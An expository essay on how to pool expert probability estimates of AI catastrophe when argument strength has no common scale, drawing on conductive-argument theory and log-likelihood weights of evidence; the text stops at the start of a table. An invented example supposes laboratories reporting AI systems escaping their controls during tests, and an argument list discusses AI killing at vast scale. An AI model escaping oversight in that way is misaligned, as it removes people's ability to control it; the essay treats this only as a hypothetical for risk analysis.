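# Pooling Expert Judgements of Catastrophic Risk When Argument Strength Has No Common Scale

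## Why estimates of catastrophe are hard to combine

Governments and researchers sometimes need a probability for an event that has never happened, such as a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity or an AI system that kills everyone. With no past cases to count, they ask experts, whose estimates sometimes differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Statisticians call combining these estimates into one pooling. The arithmetic is simple, but pooling is difficult because experts on catastrophe often argue from much the same facts and disagree about how strongly the arguments support a higher or lower probability, and there is no agreed unit for measuring an argument's strength.

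A public dispute in September 2026 brought the problem to a wide audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post drew over 110 million views (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their makers intend), agreed, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). In the same week the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs panels of forecasters, cited much lower figures from its own experts, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026).

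These estimates concern different events. Hubinger spoke of the death of all humans by about 2036. The panel, surveyed in May and June 2026, considered a catastrophe that AI directly causes and that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). The assumed conditions may differ too. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger called current risks low and had in mind a future without proper safeguards.

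The two estimates can still be compared in a limited way. Extinction by 2036 would also count as a catastrophe by 2050, unless the deaths took longer than five years. Anyone who gives extinction by 2036 a probability above 10% must therefore also give catastrophe by 2050 more than 10%, which is at least five times the panel's figure. The estimates do disagree, but the gap between the two numbers doesn't measure by how much.

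An estimate can depend more on which event is being forecast than on which expert is asked. The median expert on the institute's panel gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, but a 62% chance of a smaller AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the same date. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks. The average estimate for catastrophic harm by 2030 from one of these, AI systems with dangerous capabilities, was 21.5%. "Catastrophic" in their study could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or less tangible civilisation-scale harm. They warn that these thresholds may not be equivalent, since a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Their figure is also a mean, whereas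 the institute reports a median, which is less affected by a few very high answers.

People who repeat an estimate sometimes change the event as well. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute reports this as a 25% chance of human extinction, while Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports Amodei's estimate as 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome. Wording alone can also change the estimates within a single survey. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, describes a 2022 poll of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question specified that humans lose control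 of the AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so no one person could consistently hold both figures.

### Why no record can settle the matter

Forecasters normally settle such disputes by waiting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasting testable by tying each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) points out the difficulty of doing this when the prediction is the death of all humans. Nobody would be left to check the forecast if it came true, and human survival past the deadline would tell us little about whether a 10% estimate was too high, since an event with a 10% chance fails to happen nine times in ten.

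Past events help us estimate the risk of some catastrophes. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and because the frequency of impacts falls with size in a regular way, they can extrapolate to large impacts that no one has seen. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* treats asteroids as the exception among extinction risks because the system is purely physical. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes (sets of past events similar enough to count from). None of these bears on the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. The essay also draws the stronger conclusion that the resulting numbers have no basis fit for policy, but this does not follow from the missing record alone.

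Even when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, someone has to judge how good the argument behind the calculation is, because the result holds only if that argument is sound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) showed this with risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Suppose a physicist calculates a risk of one in a billion, and physicists make a serious mistake in one of every thousand such calculations. The reader then mostly needs to know how likely the disaster is if the physicist is mistaken, and the calculation cannot supply that.

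Forecasters' records on other questions cannot easily substitute for a common scale of argument strength, because errors about very rare events barely affect ordinary scores. *AI existential risk probabilities* compares two hypothetical forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast, except that one of them never goes below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet on the Brier score, a standard measure based on squared errors, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to show reliably who was better. That number is inflated because the two forecasters answer different sets of questions. If they answered the same ones, a rough calculation suggests that something like a hundred thousand would be enough, which is still far more than any expert on catastrophe will answer.

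### Why people with the same facts differ

Most of the evidence suggests that experts' estimates differ for reasons other than the data they hold, so sharing data may do little to narrow the spread. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into individual premises, then compared optimistic with pessimistic conclusions. On extinction, claims about present facts made up 38.6% of the premises but 19.0% of the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the others were resolved. Beliefs about cause and effect accounted for 40.1% of the root disagreements and forecasts for 25.7%.

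One of their pairs, for example, is Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher who thinks superintelligence is impossible to control in the long run. The two agree about the current state of the technology, and both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether capability will increase gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether there would be a second chance after a serious failure. A podcast is a narrow sample, and what a guest says on air may not be what led them to their view. Koçak and colleagues also sorted premises without measuring how much weight the speaker gave each one. Their result is therefore better evidence that facts are a minor source of the disagreement than that differences in weighting are the major one.

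Philosophers offer two possible reasons why people with the same evidence disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) lists eight factors that affect how likely someone is to judge a claim correctly, including evidence, background knowledge, time spent, bias and attentiveness. On that account, two people with the same evidence may differ because one of them has judged it less well. Permissivists hold, as Wilson (2017) explains, that two people can weigh the same evidence differently and both be rational, because they start from different but acceptable standards. According to the rival view, uniqueness, there is only one rational response to a given body of evidence.

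What an average represents depends on which of these views is right. If uniqueness is right, then when experts share the same evidence but give different answers, at least some of them are mistaken, and averaging might cancel some of their errors. But if permissivism is right, some of the disagreement may not come from mistakes, and an average would mix several standards into a figure that none of them supports.

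### From considerations to a pooled figure

An expert's judgement begins with considerations, which are single reasons for or against a conclusion. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, for example, had long relied on the reason that an AI would need to have wants in order to want to kill us. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes the arguments as lying in layers, with the reasons that first come to mind at the bottom, the usual rejoinders above them, and then rejoinders to those. Two people may therefore differ before they weigh any arguments, because one of them has never encountered the second layer.

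The expert then gives each consideration a weight, which is how much it counts. The weights together lead to a credence, a degree of belief stated as a probability between 0 and 1. A pooling rule combines the credences of a panel of experts into one result. By that stage, the considerations and weights are no longer visible. One expert may reach 5% by starting from a low figure and finding the arguments on both sides weak, while another may reach it by finding them strong on both sides.

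A credence p can also be stated as odds, p divided by (1 − p), so a credence of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 10, 1% is about −2, 50% is 0 and 99% is about +2. Log-odds are useful because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so their effects add up in log-odds. Evidence that multiplies the odds by eleven moves one person from 1% to 10% and another from 50% to about 92%. The second person has moved nearly five times as far in percentage points, but both have moved the same amount in log-odds. If experts report in percentage points how far an argument shifted them, their answers depend on where they started as well as on the argument.

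### What kind of scale

Whether it makes sense to add or average weights depends on their scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order. A "strong" argument outranks a "moderate" one, which outranks a "weak" one, but the scale doesn't show by how much. On an interval scale, differences are also meaningful. The gap between 10 and 20 degrees Celsius equals the gap between 20 and 30, although 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale has a true zero, so multiples are meaningful too, as with deaths or dollars. Probability also has a true zero, so a 2% risk is twice a 1% risk.

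When experts grade arguments on an ordinal scale, which argument has the higher average can depend on the numbers assigned to the grades. Suppose two experts grade two arguments. The first argument gets a "strong" and a "weak", and the second gets two "moderates". If weak, moderate and strong score 1, 2 and 3, both arguments average 2. With scores of 1, 2 and 10, the first argument wins by 5.5 to 2, and with 1, 9 and 10 it loses by 5.5 to 9. All three scorings keep the grades in order, and nothing the experts have said favours any of them.

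Saeri and colleagues had experts rate severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), on a scale where one grade covers 1 to 99 casualties and another runs up to a million deaths. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics (developers or states racing one another) both averaged 3.49. On average, the same experts put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be noise, but even if it is real, the severity averages don't show it.

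Even if each expert graded arguments consistently, their grades would have to be converted to a common scale before anyone could average them. One expert might use "strong" for a tenfold change in the odds, and another might use it for a doubling.

### What a shared scale might mean

One way for experts to share a scale is to mean the same things by terms such as "extinction", "strong argument" and "10%". Public discussion of AI has not reached that point. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom", in the phrase p(doom), may include extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, warned of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control, which leaves listeners to supply their own number. Numbers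 can also be read differently. Valentine (2026) writes in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* that, among people used to talking this way, a 20% chance that AI kills everyone means something like "unlikely but far from impossible", whereas most people assume that an expert reached the figure by some well-understood procedure, as with a rain forecast. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

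Sharing a scale could also mean that two experts who read the same argument would give it nearly the same weight, which would make the judgement intersubjective. Agreed definitions do not guarantee this. LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree on what every term means and still disagree about how much weight to give the hope of a gradual transition.

In the strongest sense, a common scale means that the grades are right, so an argument graded strong strongly supports its conclusion. Agreement among experts is poor evidence of this, because experts who share their training, or who entered a field because they already feared what it studies, may make the same errors, just as thermometers from one faulty batch can all read two degrees high.

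An average of experts' judgements is meaningless unless they mean the same thing by their terms and so answer the same question. That may be enough if the aim is only to report what a group believes. Estimating the risk itself requires more, though not necessarily agreement. If experts err in both directions, their average can be close to the truth, but if they all err in the same direction, adding more experts who share the error will not correct it. For extinction, no record of outcomes can ever show whether a panel's errors offset each other. The case for pooling therefore has to rest on how the experts reach their numbers, and above all on whether one competent person can check the weight that another gives to an argument.

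## Conductive argument: weighing reasons without units

Checking how much weight another person gives an argument requires an account of what weighing a reason involves. The philosopher Carl Wellman offered one in *Challenge and Response*, a 1971 book about how people justify moral judgements. Wellman thought that much moral reasoning is of a third kind, distinct from deduction, in which the premises guarantee the conclusion, and from induction, which for him meant testing a hypothesis by its consequences. He called it conduction, from the Latin for "bring together". By his definition, which *Appeals to Considerations* (Hitchcock 2013) quotes, the reasoner draws a conclusion about an individual case "non-conclusively" from one or more premises about that case, without appealing to other cases. The last condition seems to suit unprecedented events, for which there are no other cases.

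*Conductive Arguments* (Possin 2016) sets out Wellman's three patterns of conduction. In the first, a single reason supports the conclusion: you ought to help a man because he has been kind to you. In the second, there are several reasons, each of which may count on its own: you ought to take your son to a film because you promised, the film is good and you have nothing better to do. The third pattern also includes reasons against the conclusion. For example, although the lawn needs cutting, you ought to take your son to the film because it is ideal for children and will be gone tomorrow. Most later writers mean this third pattern by "conductive argument", and it is the one that matters for catastrophic risk.

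Reasoning of this general kind is common. Hitchcock found it in 28% of a sample of arguments from books in a university library and 49% of a sample from callers to radio talk shows.

### Hefting instead of measuring

Wellman compared weighing reasons in the third pattern to hefting, which means lifting objects in the hands to feel which is heavier. Hefting compares objects without units of weight and relies on the person's own judgement rather than an automatic procedure. He rejected the more natural image of a balance, with the reasons for in one pan and the reasons against in the other. *Wellman And Govier On Weighing Considerations In Conductive Pro And Contra Arguments* (Fischer, 2010) quotes his explanation that a balance suggests "too mechanical a process" and the possibility of everyone reading off the same result.

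This is an awkward starting point for pooling judgements, because Wellman was objecting to the feature that a common scale is supposed to have. According to Possin, Wellman also held that a person who doubts whether they have thought an argument through correctly can only "think it through again", and he admitted that this check is "notoriously unreliable".

Wellman also proposed a social test, in which a sound argument should survive unlimited criticism from people who think in the "normal way". In *A dialectical view on conduction*, Yu and Zenker (2019) attribute what these people have in common to a ranking of values they all find acceptable. If so, the test works only among people who already roughly agree about what matters most.

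### Govier's test of exceptions

Trudy Govier's textbook *A Practical Study of Argument* did much to spread Wellman's idea. She dropped the requirement that the argument concern an individual case, and she proposed a test of how strong a reason is. On her account, every reason relies on a generalisation. If cutting social costs is a reason to legalise one practice, then, other things being equal, it is a reason to legalise any practice that cuts social costs. The words "other things being equal" allow exceptions, and the narrower the range of exceptions, the stronger the reason.

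Govier's main example is an argument for legalizing voluntary euthanasia for terminally ill patients. She gives four reasons, and Hitchcock reports the strength she assigned to each.

| Reason for legalising | Generalisation behind it, other things being equal | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible adults should be able to choose whether to live or die | A practice that consists of chosen actions should be legal | Comparatively weak |
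| It would save many patients from unbearable pain | A practice that saves people from great pain should be legal | Comparatively strong |
| It would cut social costs | A practice that cuts social costs should be legal | Comparatively weak |
| It would spare relatives the agony of watching | A practice that avoids suffering should be legal | Comparatively strong |

The reason about costs is weak because exceptions are easy to find. Abolishing schools for the blind or ending pensions for everyone over eighty would save money, but few people would support either.

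Govier's argument also acknowledges two reasons against its conclusion: there is some danger of abuse, and doctors cannot be certain that nobody will find a cure. She did not apply the test to these. Hitchcock tried, and found that both needed more detail first. The danger of abuse would be a strong reason if it meant that a non-negligible number of people would die against their will. The strength of the second reason depends on how likely a cure is to arrive before the patient dies. In both cases, someone has to estimate a probability before judging the reason's strength, so the test cannot supply that probability.

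Govier also did not carry out the final steps of her own procedure, which are to judge how strong each side is as a whole and whether the difference is large enough. Hitchcock counts nine judgements, each open to error, that the procedure requires for an argument with three reasons for and two against: one for each reason, one for each side as a whole, one for the difference between the sides, and one for how large a difference is enough.

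The philosopher Harald Wohlrapp attacked the test itself. In the passage that Fischer quotes, he asks why an argument should be weaker because its generalisation has more exceptions, and whether the exceptions can be counted at all. A general principle leaves out the details of particular situations, so one can produce as many exceptions as one likes by imagining different situations.

Fischer replies that the number of cases that fall under the exceptions matters, not the number of kinds of exception someone can list. Nobody reports how many exceptions the US Congress made to the principle of cutting social costs between 2005 and 2009, for example. But people who live in a developed democracy know of a great many cases in which their society bears a cost for the sake of something else, and of comparatively few in which it knowingly tolerates unbearable pain to save money. They can tell this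 without counting, just as a shopper can see which supermarket queue is longest. Psychologists call this ability the approximate number sense, and other animals have it too.

The reply works well in the case of euthanasia, because the cases exist and many people know them. It does not answer a further objection from the logician Robert Pinto, which Fischer and Jin (2011) report in *Issues in conductive argument weight*. To recognise the schools for the blind as an exception, one must already have judged that the children's claims outweigh the savings. Govier's test is supposed to measure how strong a reason is, but we have to compare strengths before we can apply it. Two people who disagree about strength may therefore disagree about what the exceptions are, and each will then finish the test with the view they started with.

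### Can a group share felt weights?

Fischer's larger aim was to show that hefting need not be private. Someone who lifts several objects can feel that some are much heavier than others, some a little heavier, and some about the same. From these comparisons, the person can sort the objects into perhaps five grades, from very light to very heavy. The boundaries between grades are blurred, but the grades are not a matter of taste in the way that preferring chocolate to vanilla is. If one object felt far heavier than another and a mechanical scale showed the reverse, we would conclude that the scale was broken.

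Suppose this person belongs to a band of about forty people, some strong and some frail, who all lift the same objects. People of middling strength will roughly agree on which objects are heavy, and their grades become the standard. A trained weightlifter finds most things light, but the others know this and allow for it. Felt weight is then intersubjective, even though nobody has used a number. Fischer thinks the grades people give to reasons, such as "strong", "moderate" and "weak", can work in the same way. If two people disagree about a grade, each can argue for their own.

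In *Critical Review of Conductive Argument*, a review of the book that included a version of this account, Paglieri (2013) calls the claim of intersubjectivity "especially controversial". Paglieri thinks that people who weigh reasons differently usually have different priorities. That seems right for euthanasia, but differing priorities are less of a problem for estimates of catastrophe, where both sides generally agree that the outcome would be terrible. Fischer's account is difficult to apply to catastrophes for a different reason.

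The weightlifter and the frailest member of the band disagree about which objects are heavy, but they would rank the objects by weight in much the same order. Once the others know how strong each person is, they can translate one person's grades into another's. Experts on catastrophe might likewise differ only in how readily they call an argument "strong". But they might also rank the arguments differently. One expert may be persuaded more by the hope that AI will develop gradually than by the fear that a serious failure would leave no second chance, while another is persuaded more by the fear. Adjusting for how each expert uses the word "strong" cannot reconcile those rankings. Only an experiment can show how often this happens. Hitchcock suggested testing Govier's procedure by having trained evaluators grade the same arguments.

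Allowing for the weightlifter's strength is also easy, because anyone can see it in what he lifts, whatever he says about a particular stone. It is much harder to tell whether an expert who finds the argument for AI catastrophe weak is complacent or well informed. The obvious test is whether the argument really is weak, which is the point in dispute.

The middle of a group can set the standard for "heavy", but not for how strongly an argument supports a forecast. Calling a stone heavy partly means that someone of ordinary strength would struggle with it, so if everyone became twice as strong, fewer stones would be heavy. But catastrophe would not become more likely if a whole group came to find the case for it twice as persuasive.

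Finally, the members of the band have lifted the objects they grade. Fischer argues that people share weights because they share experience. He compares ordinary moral judgement to the common law, in which judges' decisions over many cases gradually reveal which values take priority. He limits his claim mainly to arguments about values. No one has a comparable stock of decided cases for an event that has never happened, so experts assessing one are like band members grading an object from a description.

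Some parts of an argument about catastrophe draw on common experience. Most people have seen organisations cut corners under competitive pressure, and a panel might well agree on how strong a reason this is to expect careless AI development. But the panel has no similar experience of careless development leading to the deaths of hundreds of millions of people.

Even among people who share experience, how strong an argument feels may depend on how someone presents it. Paglieri points to research in marketing and social psychology which found that, in some contexts, messages that admit opposing points persuade people more than one-sided messages do. This may be a rational response, since admitting an objection suggests that the speaker has considered it and found that the argument survives. But it means that mentioning a reason against a conclusion can make the argument for it feel stronger.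 A panel that reads a balanced briefing may therefore grade the same reason differently from a panel that reads a one-sided briefing.

### When agreed grades give no verdict

Even if everyone agreed on the grade of every reason, they might still disagree about the conclusion. Fischer's example is an argument with four strong reasons for its conclusion, five moderate reasons against and five weak reasons against. If strong, moderate and weak reasons score 3, 2 and 1, the reasons for total 12 and the reasons against total 15, so the conclusion fails. If the scores are 10, 5 and 2, the totals are 40 and 35, and the conclusion stands. (Fischer's text swaps the two outcomes, but this does not affect the point.) Fischer sees no rational basis for choosing one set of scores over the other.

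Let a strong reason score *s*, a moderate one *m* and a weak one *w*. The reasons for win if 4*s* is greater than 5*m* + 5*w*, which means a strong reason must score more than 1.25 times as much as a moderate and a weak reason together. The first set of scores fails this test, because 3 is less than 3.75, and the second passes, because 10 is greater than 8.75. Grades that only rank reasons by strength therefore can't settle which side wins here.

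In some arguments, each con can be matched with a different pro of at least the same grade, so the cons cannot outweigh the pros however the reasons are scored. Benjamin Franklin used a similar method when he listed pros and cons and struck out those of equal weight on opposite sides. Fischer's example allows no such matching in either direction, because one side has more reasons and the other has stronger ones. Disputes about catastrophe can easily have this structure, with a few alarming considerations on one side and many modest reassurances on the other.

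Adding up scores also assumes that the reasons are separate. In the euthanasia argument, the patient's pain and the relatives' agony at watching it are partly the same fact, so a total that includes both may count some of it twice. Someone could also raise the total for one side by splitting a reason into two.

Fischer concludes that scores are a "game technology", useful for some decisions but not for judging how good an argument is. He acknowledges that he has little to replace them with. He observes that people tend to sort considerations into major and minor ones and use the minor ones only if the major ones tie, but he doubts that logic has much more to offer. An argument may be impossible to resolve if it has two strong reasons on each side and an additional weak reason on one side.

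Another possibility is to compare the two sides directly, each as a whole. Pinto thought such comparative judgements were usually the best we could hope for, and Hitchcock notes that they are enough to decide whether to accept a conclusion. They avoid the problem of scoring, but they also make the individual grades unnecessary, so a second person can no longer check the result reason by reason. And a comparison can show that one side has the stronger case without showing whether the risk is 2% or 20%. Zenker (2011), in *Deduction, Induction, Conduction*, attaches a positive number to each reason and adds up the two sides, but observes that for any claim about which side is stronger, some assignment of weights will make it true. The numbers constrain the conclusion only if something outside the argument fixes them, and formal models of argument strength try to provide this.

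### Is conduction a separate kind of argument?

Several philosophers doubt that Wellman discovered a distinct kind of argument. Possin maintains that most so-called conductive arguments are ordinary inductive ones, in the broad sense that their premises make the conclusion probable without guaranteeing it. Suppose you draw 1,000 marbles at random from a jar, replacing each one, and 90% are red. You predict that the next will be red, even though 10% were not. This is standard induction, yet it fits Wellman's third pattern because it includes a reason for the conclusion and a reason against it.

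Possin regards the remaining conductive arguments as thin versions of a position paper, by which he means a full defence of a view that answers objections and criticises rival views. A list of pros and cons leaves out the replies to objections. If one person knows the reply to an objection and another does not, a list of their grades will make it look as if they weigh the objection differently.

He also points out that one side can outweigh the other and still be too weak to justify its conclusion. If the reasons for a claim make it 20% probable and the reasons against it make its denial 10% probable, the reasons for it are stronger, but nobody should accept the claim. These figures are only an illustration, since the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 100% once all the evidence is considered.

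Adler (2013) went further in *Are Conductive Arguments Possible?*, arguing that they are not. Someone who concludes that they ought to take their son to the film accepts this outright, and can then act on it without returning to the reasons. According to Adler, they are entitled to do so only if something has nullified the opposing reason, that the lawn needs cutting. But a conductive argument is supposed to leave opposing reasons in force. This objection has less force against estimates of risk than against verdicts about what to do. An expert who arrives at a credence of 10% has not accepted that the catastrophe will happen, and the reasons on both sides can still affect the number.

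Hitchcock accepts conductive argument as a distinct form of reasoning but defines it more narrowly. The conclusion must assign a status, such as "good hotel" or "white lie", that depends entirely on the thing's features. If two hotels are alike in every relevant respect, either both are worth returning to or neither is. Predictions are different because later events show whether they were right, whatever anyone thought of the reasons. Judging whether a factor makes an event more likely also requires evidence about causes, whereas we can work out what makes a hotel good largely by reflection. Hitchcock therefore excludes forecasts, although Govier had included economic ones.

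Even for the arguments he includes, Hitchcock thinks that weighing is only one way to judge them and perhaps a last resort. He takes an example from the debates of 1787 and 1788 over ratifying the US Constitution. Opponents objected that it gave the national government dangerous powers, and supporters did not persuade them by answering that its merits outweighed its defects. The supporters who wrote as "Publius" asked instead whether each power was necessary and, if so, whether there were adequate safeguards against its abuse. Oregon's law on assisted dying similarly turns the objection about abuse into a set of conditions, including a second doctor, waiting periods and a right to withdraw the request, so nobody had to decide how much the objection weighed.

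Forecasters can sometimes do the same. If two experts disagree about the risk from AI because one expects proper safeguards and the other does not, each can estimate the risk both with and without safeguards. They may find that they agree on both estimates and differ only on how likely the safeguards are.

Bermejo-Luque (2019), in *The Appraisal of Conductions*, argues that conduction is a special type of inference but needs no special standards. To judge any argument, we assess the statement "if these premises are true, then so is the conclusion". This statement should be necessary in a deductive argument, probable in an inductive one, and plausible or simply true in a conductive one. Suppose someone says that there is a traffic jam on Sunset Boulevard but we won't be late, because we are taking a short cut. The argument is stronger if the short cut avoids Sunset Boulevard than if it begins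 on the far side of it. The traffic jam is a concession, not a premise, but it affects how plausible the if-then statement is.

This replaces separate weights with one judgement, which avoids having to score and add them. But the judgement is no easier to share, because whoever assesses the statement must take account of all the relevant information, including objections the arguer never mentioned, and two people can disagree about the result just as they can about weights. Bermejo-Luque also classifies an argument as inductive if the link between its premises and conclusion is a matter of probability, so an expert's case for a 10% risk would not count as conduction.

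Possin, Hitchcock and Bermejo-Luque would thus all be reluctant to call a forecast of catastrophe a conductive argument in any distinctive sense. Someone still has to decide how much each consideration changes the probability, but this reluctance suggests that the decision should rest on evidence about causes and frequencies where there is any, and that agreement about values will not be enough.

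### A catastrophe argument in conductive form

Zenker lays out a conductive argument about whether to fly to a conference by listing the considerations on each side, then a premise that one side outweighs the other, and then the conclusion. A short argument about AI might look like this in the same form:

- **Against:** AI may improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.
- **Against:** To kill on a vast scale, an AI system would need physical means, and people would try to stop it.
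- **For:** Companies and states are racing one another and are tempted to cut corners on safety.
- **For:** Developers have no fully reliable way to make an AI system pursue what they intend.
- **For:** A serious failure might leave no second chance.
- **On balance:** The considerations for outweigh the considerations against.
- **Conclusion:** There is a serious danger that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050.

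Govier's test gives no stable answer here. One reason to expect catastrophe is that developers lack a fully reliable way to control what they build. One generalisation behind it is that, other things being equal, a technology its makers cannot fully control is likely to kill people on a vast scale. Exceptions are common, from early steam boilers to the first aircraft, so the reason is very weak. A pessimist would object that boilers cannot plan, and would restrict the generalisation to systems that can out-plan the people trying to control them. No past machine could do that, so there are no exceptions and the reason, if the test is taken literally, is very strong. Fischer could answer Wohlrapp by pointing to cases that everybody knows, but this generalisation has no such cases.

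The conclusion also depends on what counts as a "serious danger". Whether a given chance of so many deaths qualifies is partly a question of values, and people might come to share a standard for this in the way that Fischer describes. The size of the chance, however, is a prediction. Two forecasters who put it at 2% and 10% could both accept every line of the argument, including the on-balance premise, because the argument includes no measure of how much one side outweighs the other.

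## Formal models that give an argument a strength

A model that measures how much one side of an argument outweighs the other needs a number for each reason and a rule for combining the numbers. The simplest rule is addition, which Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* sets out for decisions. Each factor that bears on an act scores +1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent. The rule multiplies each score by the factor's weight, which is positive if the factor favours the act and negative if it counts against it, and adds the results. A person ought to do the act if the total is above zero. For example, if a toothache has a weight of 5 as a reason to see the dentist and a fee has a weight of −2, someone with a toothache who must pay gets 5 − 2 = 3 and should go. Without the toothache, the total is −5 − 2 = −7, and they should stay at home.

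Errol Lord and Barry Maguire, who edited the 2016 collection *Weighing Reasons*, find additivity attractive because it is intuitive and workable. Additivity requires reasons to be separable, meaning the weight of one doesn't depend on which others are present. The philosopher John Broome also talks of weighing reasons but thinks, in a passage that Keeling quotes, that a weight need not be "anything so precise as a number". If he is right, we can sometimes tell which side is heavier without being able to calculate a total.

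### Why weights do not always add up

Shelly Kagan objected in 1988 that moral philosophers were tacitly assuming that the moral factors in a case add together. James Rachels had compared two men who each set out to drown an innocent cousin. One drowns the cousin, while the other finds the cousin already drowning and stands by. The two seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. This follows only if the difference between killing and letting die contributes the same amount in every case. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports, Kagan replied that another pair of cases could differ in exactly this way and the killing would seem far worse. He also asked why the factors should be added rather than multiplied or combined by some other function.

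His objection also applies to estimates of risk. A race between AI developers might matter a great deal if methods for controlling AI systems were poor, but it would matter little if those methods were fully reliable, so no single weight for the race fits both situations.

Addition also double-counts when reasons overlap, as the patient's pain and the relatives' agony do in the euthanasia argument. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, shows that unrestricted addition would give everything a value of zero. If the value of two facts together always equalled the sum of their separate values, then "X and X" would have twice the value of X. But "X and X" is just X, so the value of X would have to be zero. Brown therefore restricts addition to parts that do not overlap.

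Adding weights also requires a true zero, which experts' grades lack. Two reasons of weight 2 balance one reason of weight 4, but if we raise every weight by 1, the pair totals 6 and the single reason 5.

Reasons can interact without overlapping. Keeling imagines a bomb that will destroy all life on Earth if two switches, one in London and one in Chicago, are in opposite positions. Both switches are up. Two villains, unaware of each other, each plan to flip a different switch at midnight. We ought to panic if exactly one of them gets past the guards. If both do, or neither does, the switches match and nothing happens. No pair of weights can reproduce this. The total must be negative when both villains get through, but when neither does, every score changes sign, so the total becomes positive and wrongly implies that we ought to panic.

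Defenders of addition answer that the basic reason to panic is that the bomb will go off, and that the villains matter only because of that. Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, accordingly limits addition to basic reasons that do not overlap, and lets context change the reasons' weights before they are added. Suppose that helping Bert alone and helping Ernie alone each have a weight of 10, but helping both has a weight of 18. The weights still add up if each benefit weighs only 9 when the other is also available.

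That move keeps the sum but makes the weights harder to find. Tucker proposes inferring the weights from verdicts about which acts are permissible. This may be feasible in ethics, because people agree about many cases. Experts on catastrophe disagree about the verdict itself, so two experts using this method would infer different weights.

### Reasons to believe and reasons to act

Philosophers developed most of these ideas for decisions about what to do, whereas an expert who estimates a risk is deciding what to believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons*, Selim Berker and Stewart Cohen argue that reasons for action and reasons for belief combine in different ways, while Tucker defends a single account of both. The problems of overlap and interaction affect both kinds of reason.

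Other parts of the theory barely apply to belief. If saving a child would leave you severely burned, the burns justify standing by but do not require it. Several philosophers therefore give a reason two weights, one for how well it justifies an act and another for how far it requires one. Few epistemologists think evidence leaves a person with options in this way. Special ties, such as marriage, can also make one life count for more in a decision, but they have no bearing on whether an event will happen.

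Nair (2021), in *“Adding Up” Reasons*, also finds a structural difference between reasons for action and reasons for belief. A promise to help Callie move house is a reason to help her, but helping her is not a reason for having made the promise. Evidence works in both directions, so if smoke raises the probability of fire, then fire raises the probability of smoke. Nair therefore uses probabilities to measure reasons for belief. For reasons for action, Nair uses a model by Itai Sher that also includes utilities. Utilities measure how good or bad the outcomes are, and an estimate of risk needs only the probabilities.

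### Weight as a log likelihood ratio

Suppose a meteorologist forecasts rain. If she is ten times as likely to forecast rain when it is coming as when it is not, her forecast is very good evidence. If she is equally likely to do so either way, it is no evidence at all. The comparison between these two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and its logarithm gives the weight of the evidence *E* for a hypothesis *H*:

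weight = log [ P(*E* if *H* is true) / P(*E* if *H* is false) ]

A ratio of 1 gives a weight of zero, and evidence against the hypothesis has a negative weight. The statistician I. J. Good championed this measure under the name "weight of evidence". Nair chooses it because the combined weight of two pieces of evidence is exactly the sum of their separate weights if the pieces are independent of each other both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. We add this sum to the old log-odds to get the new log-odds.

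In an invented example, an expert starts with a credence of 1% in an AI catastrophe by 2050. Two laboratories then each report that an AI system escaped its controls during a test. The expert thinks each report is five times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. A new method of control then does well in a large trial, and the expert thinks this result is a quarter as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not.

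| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Log-odds (base 10) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 1 to 99 | −2.00 | 1% |
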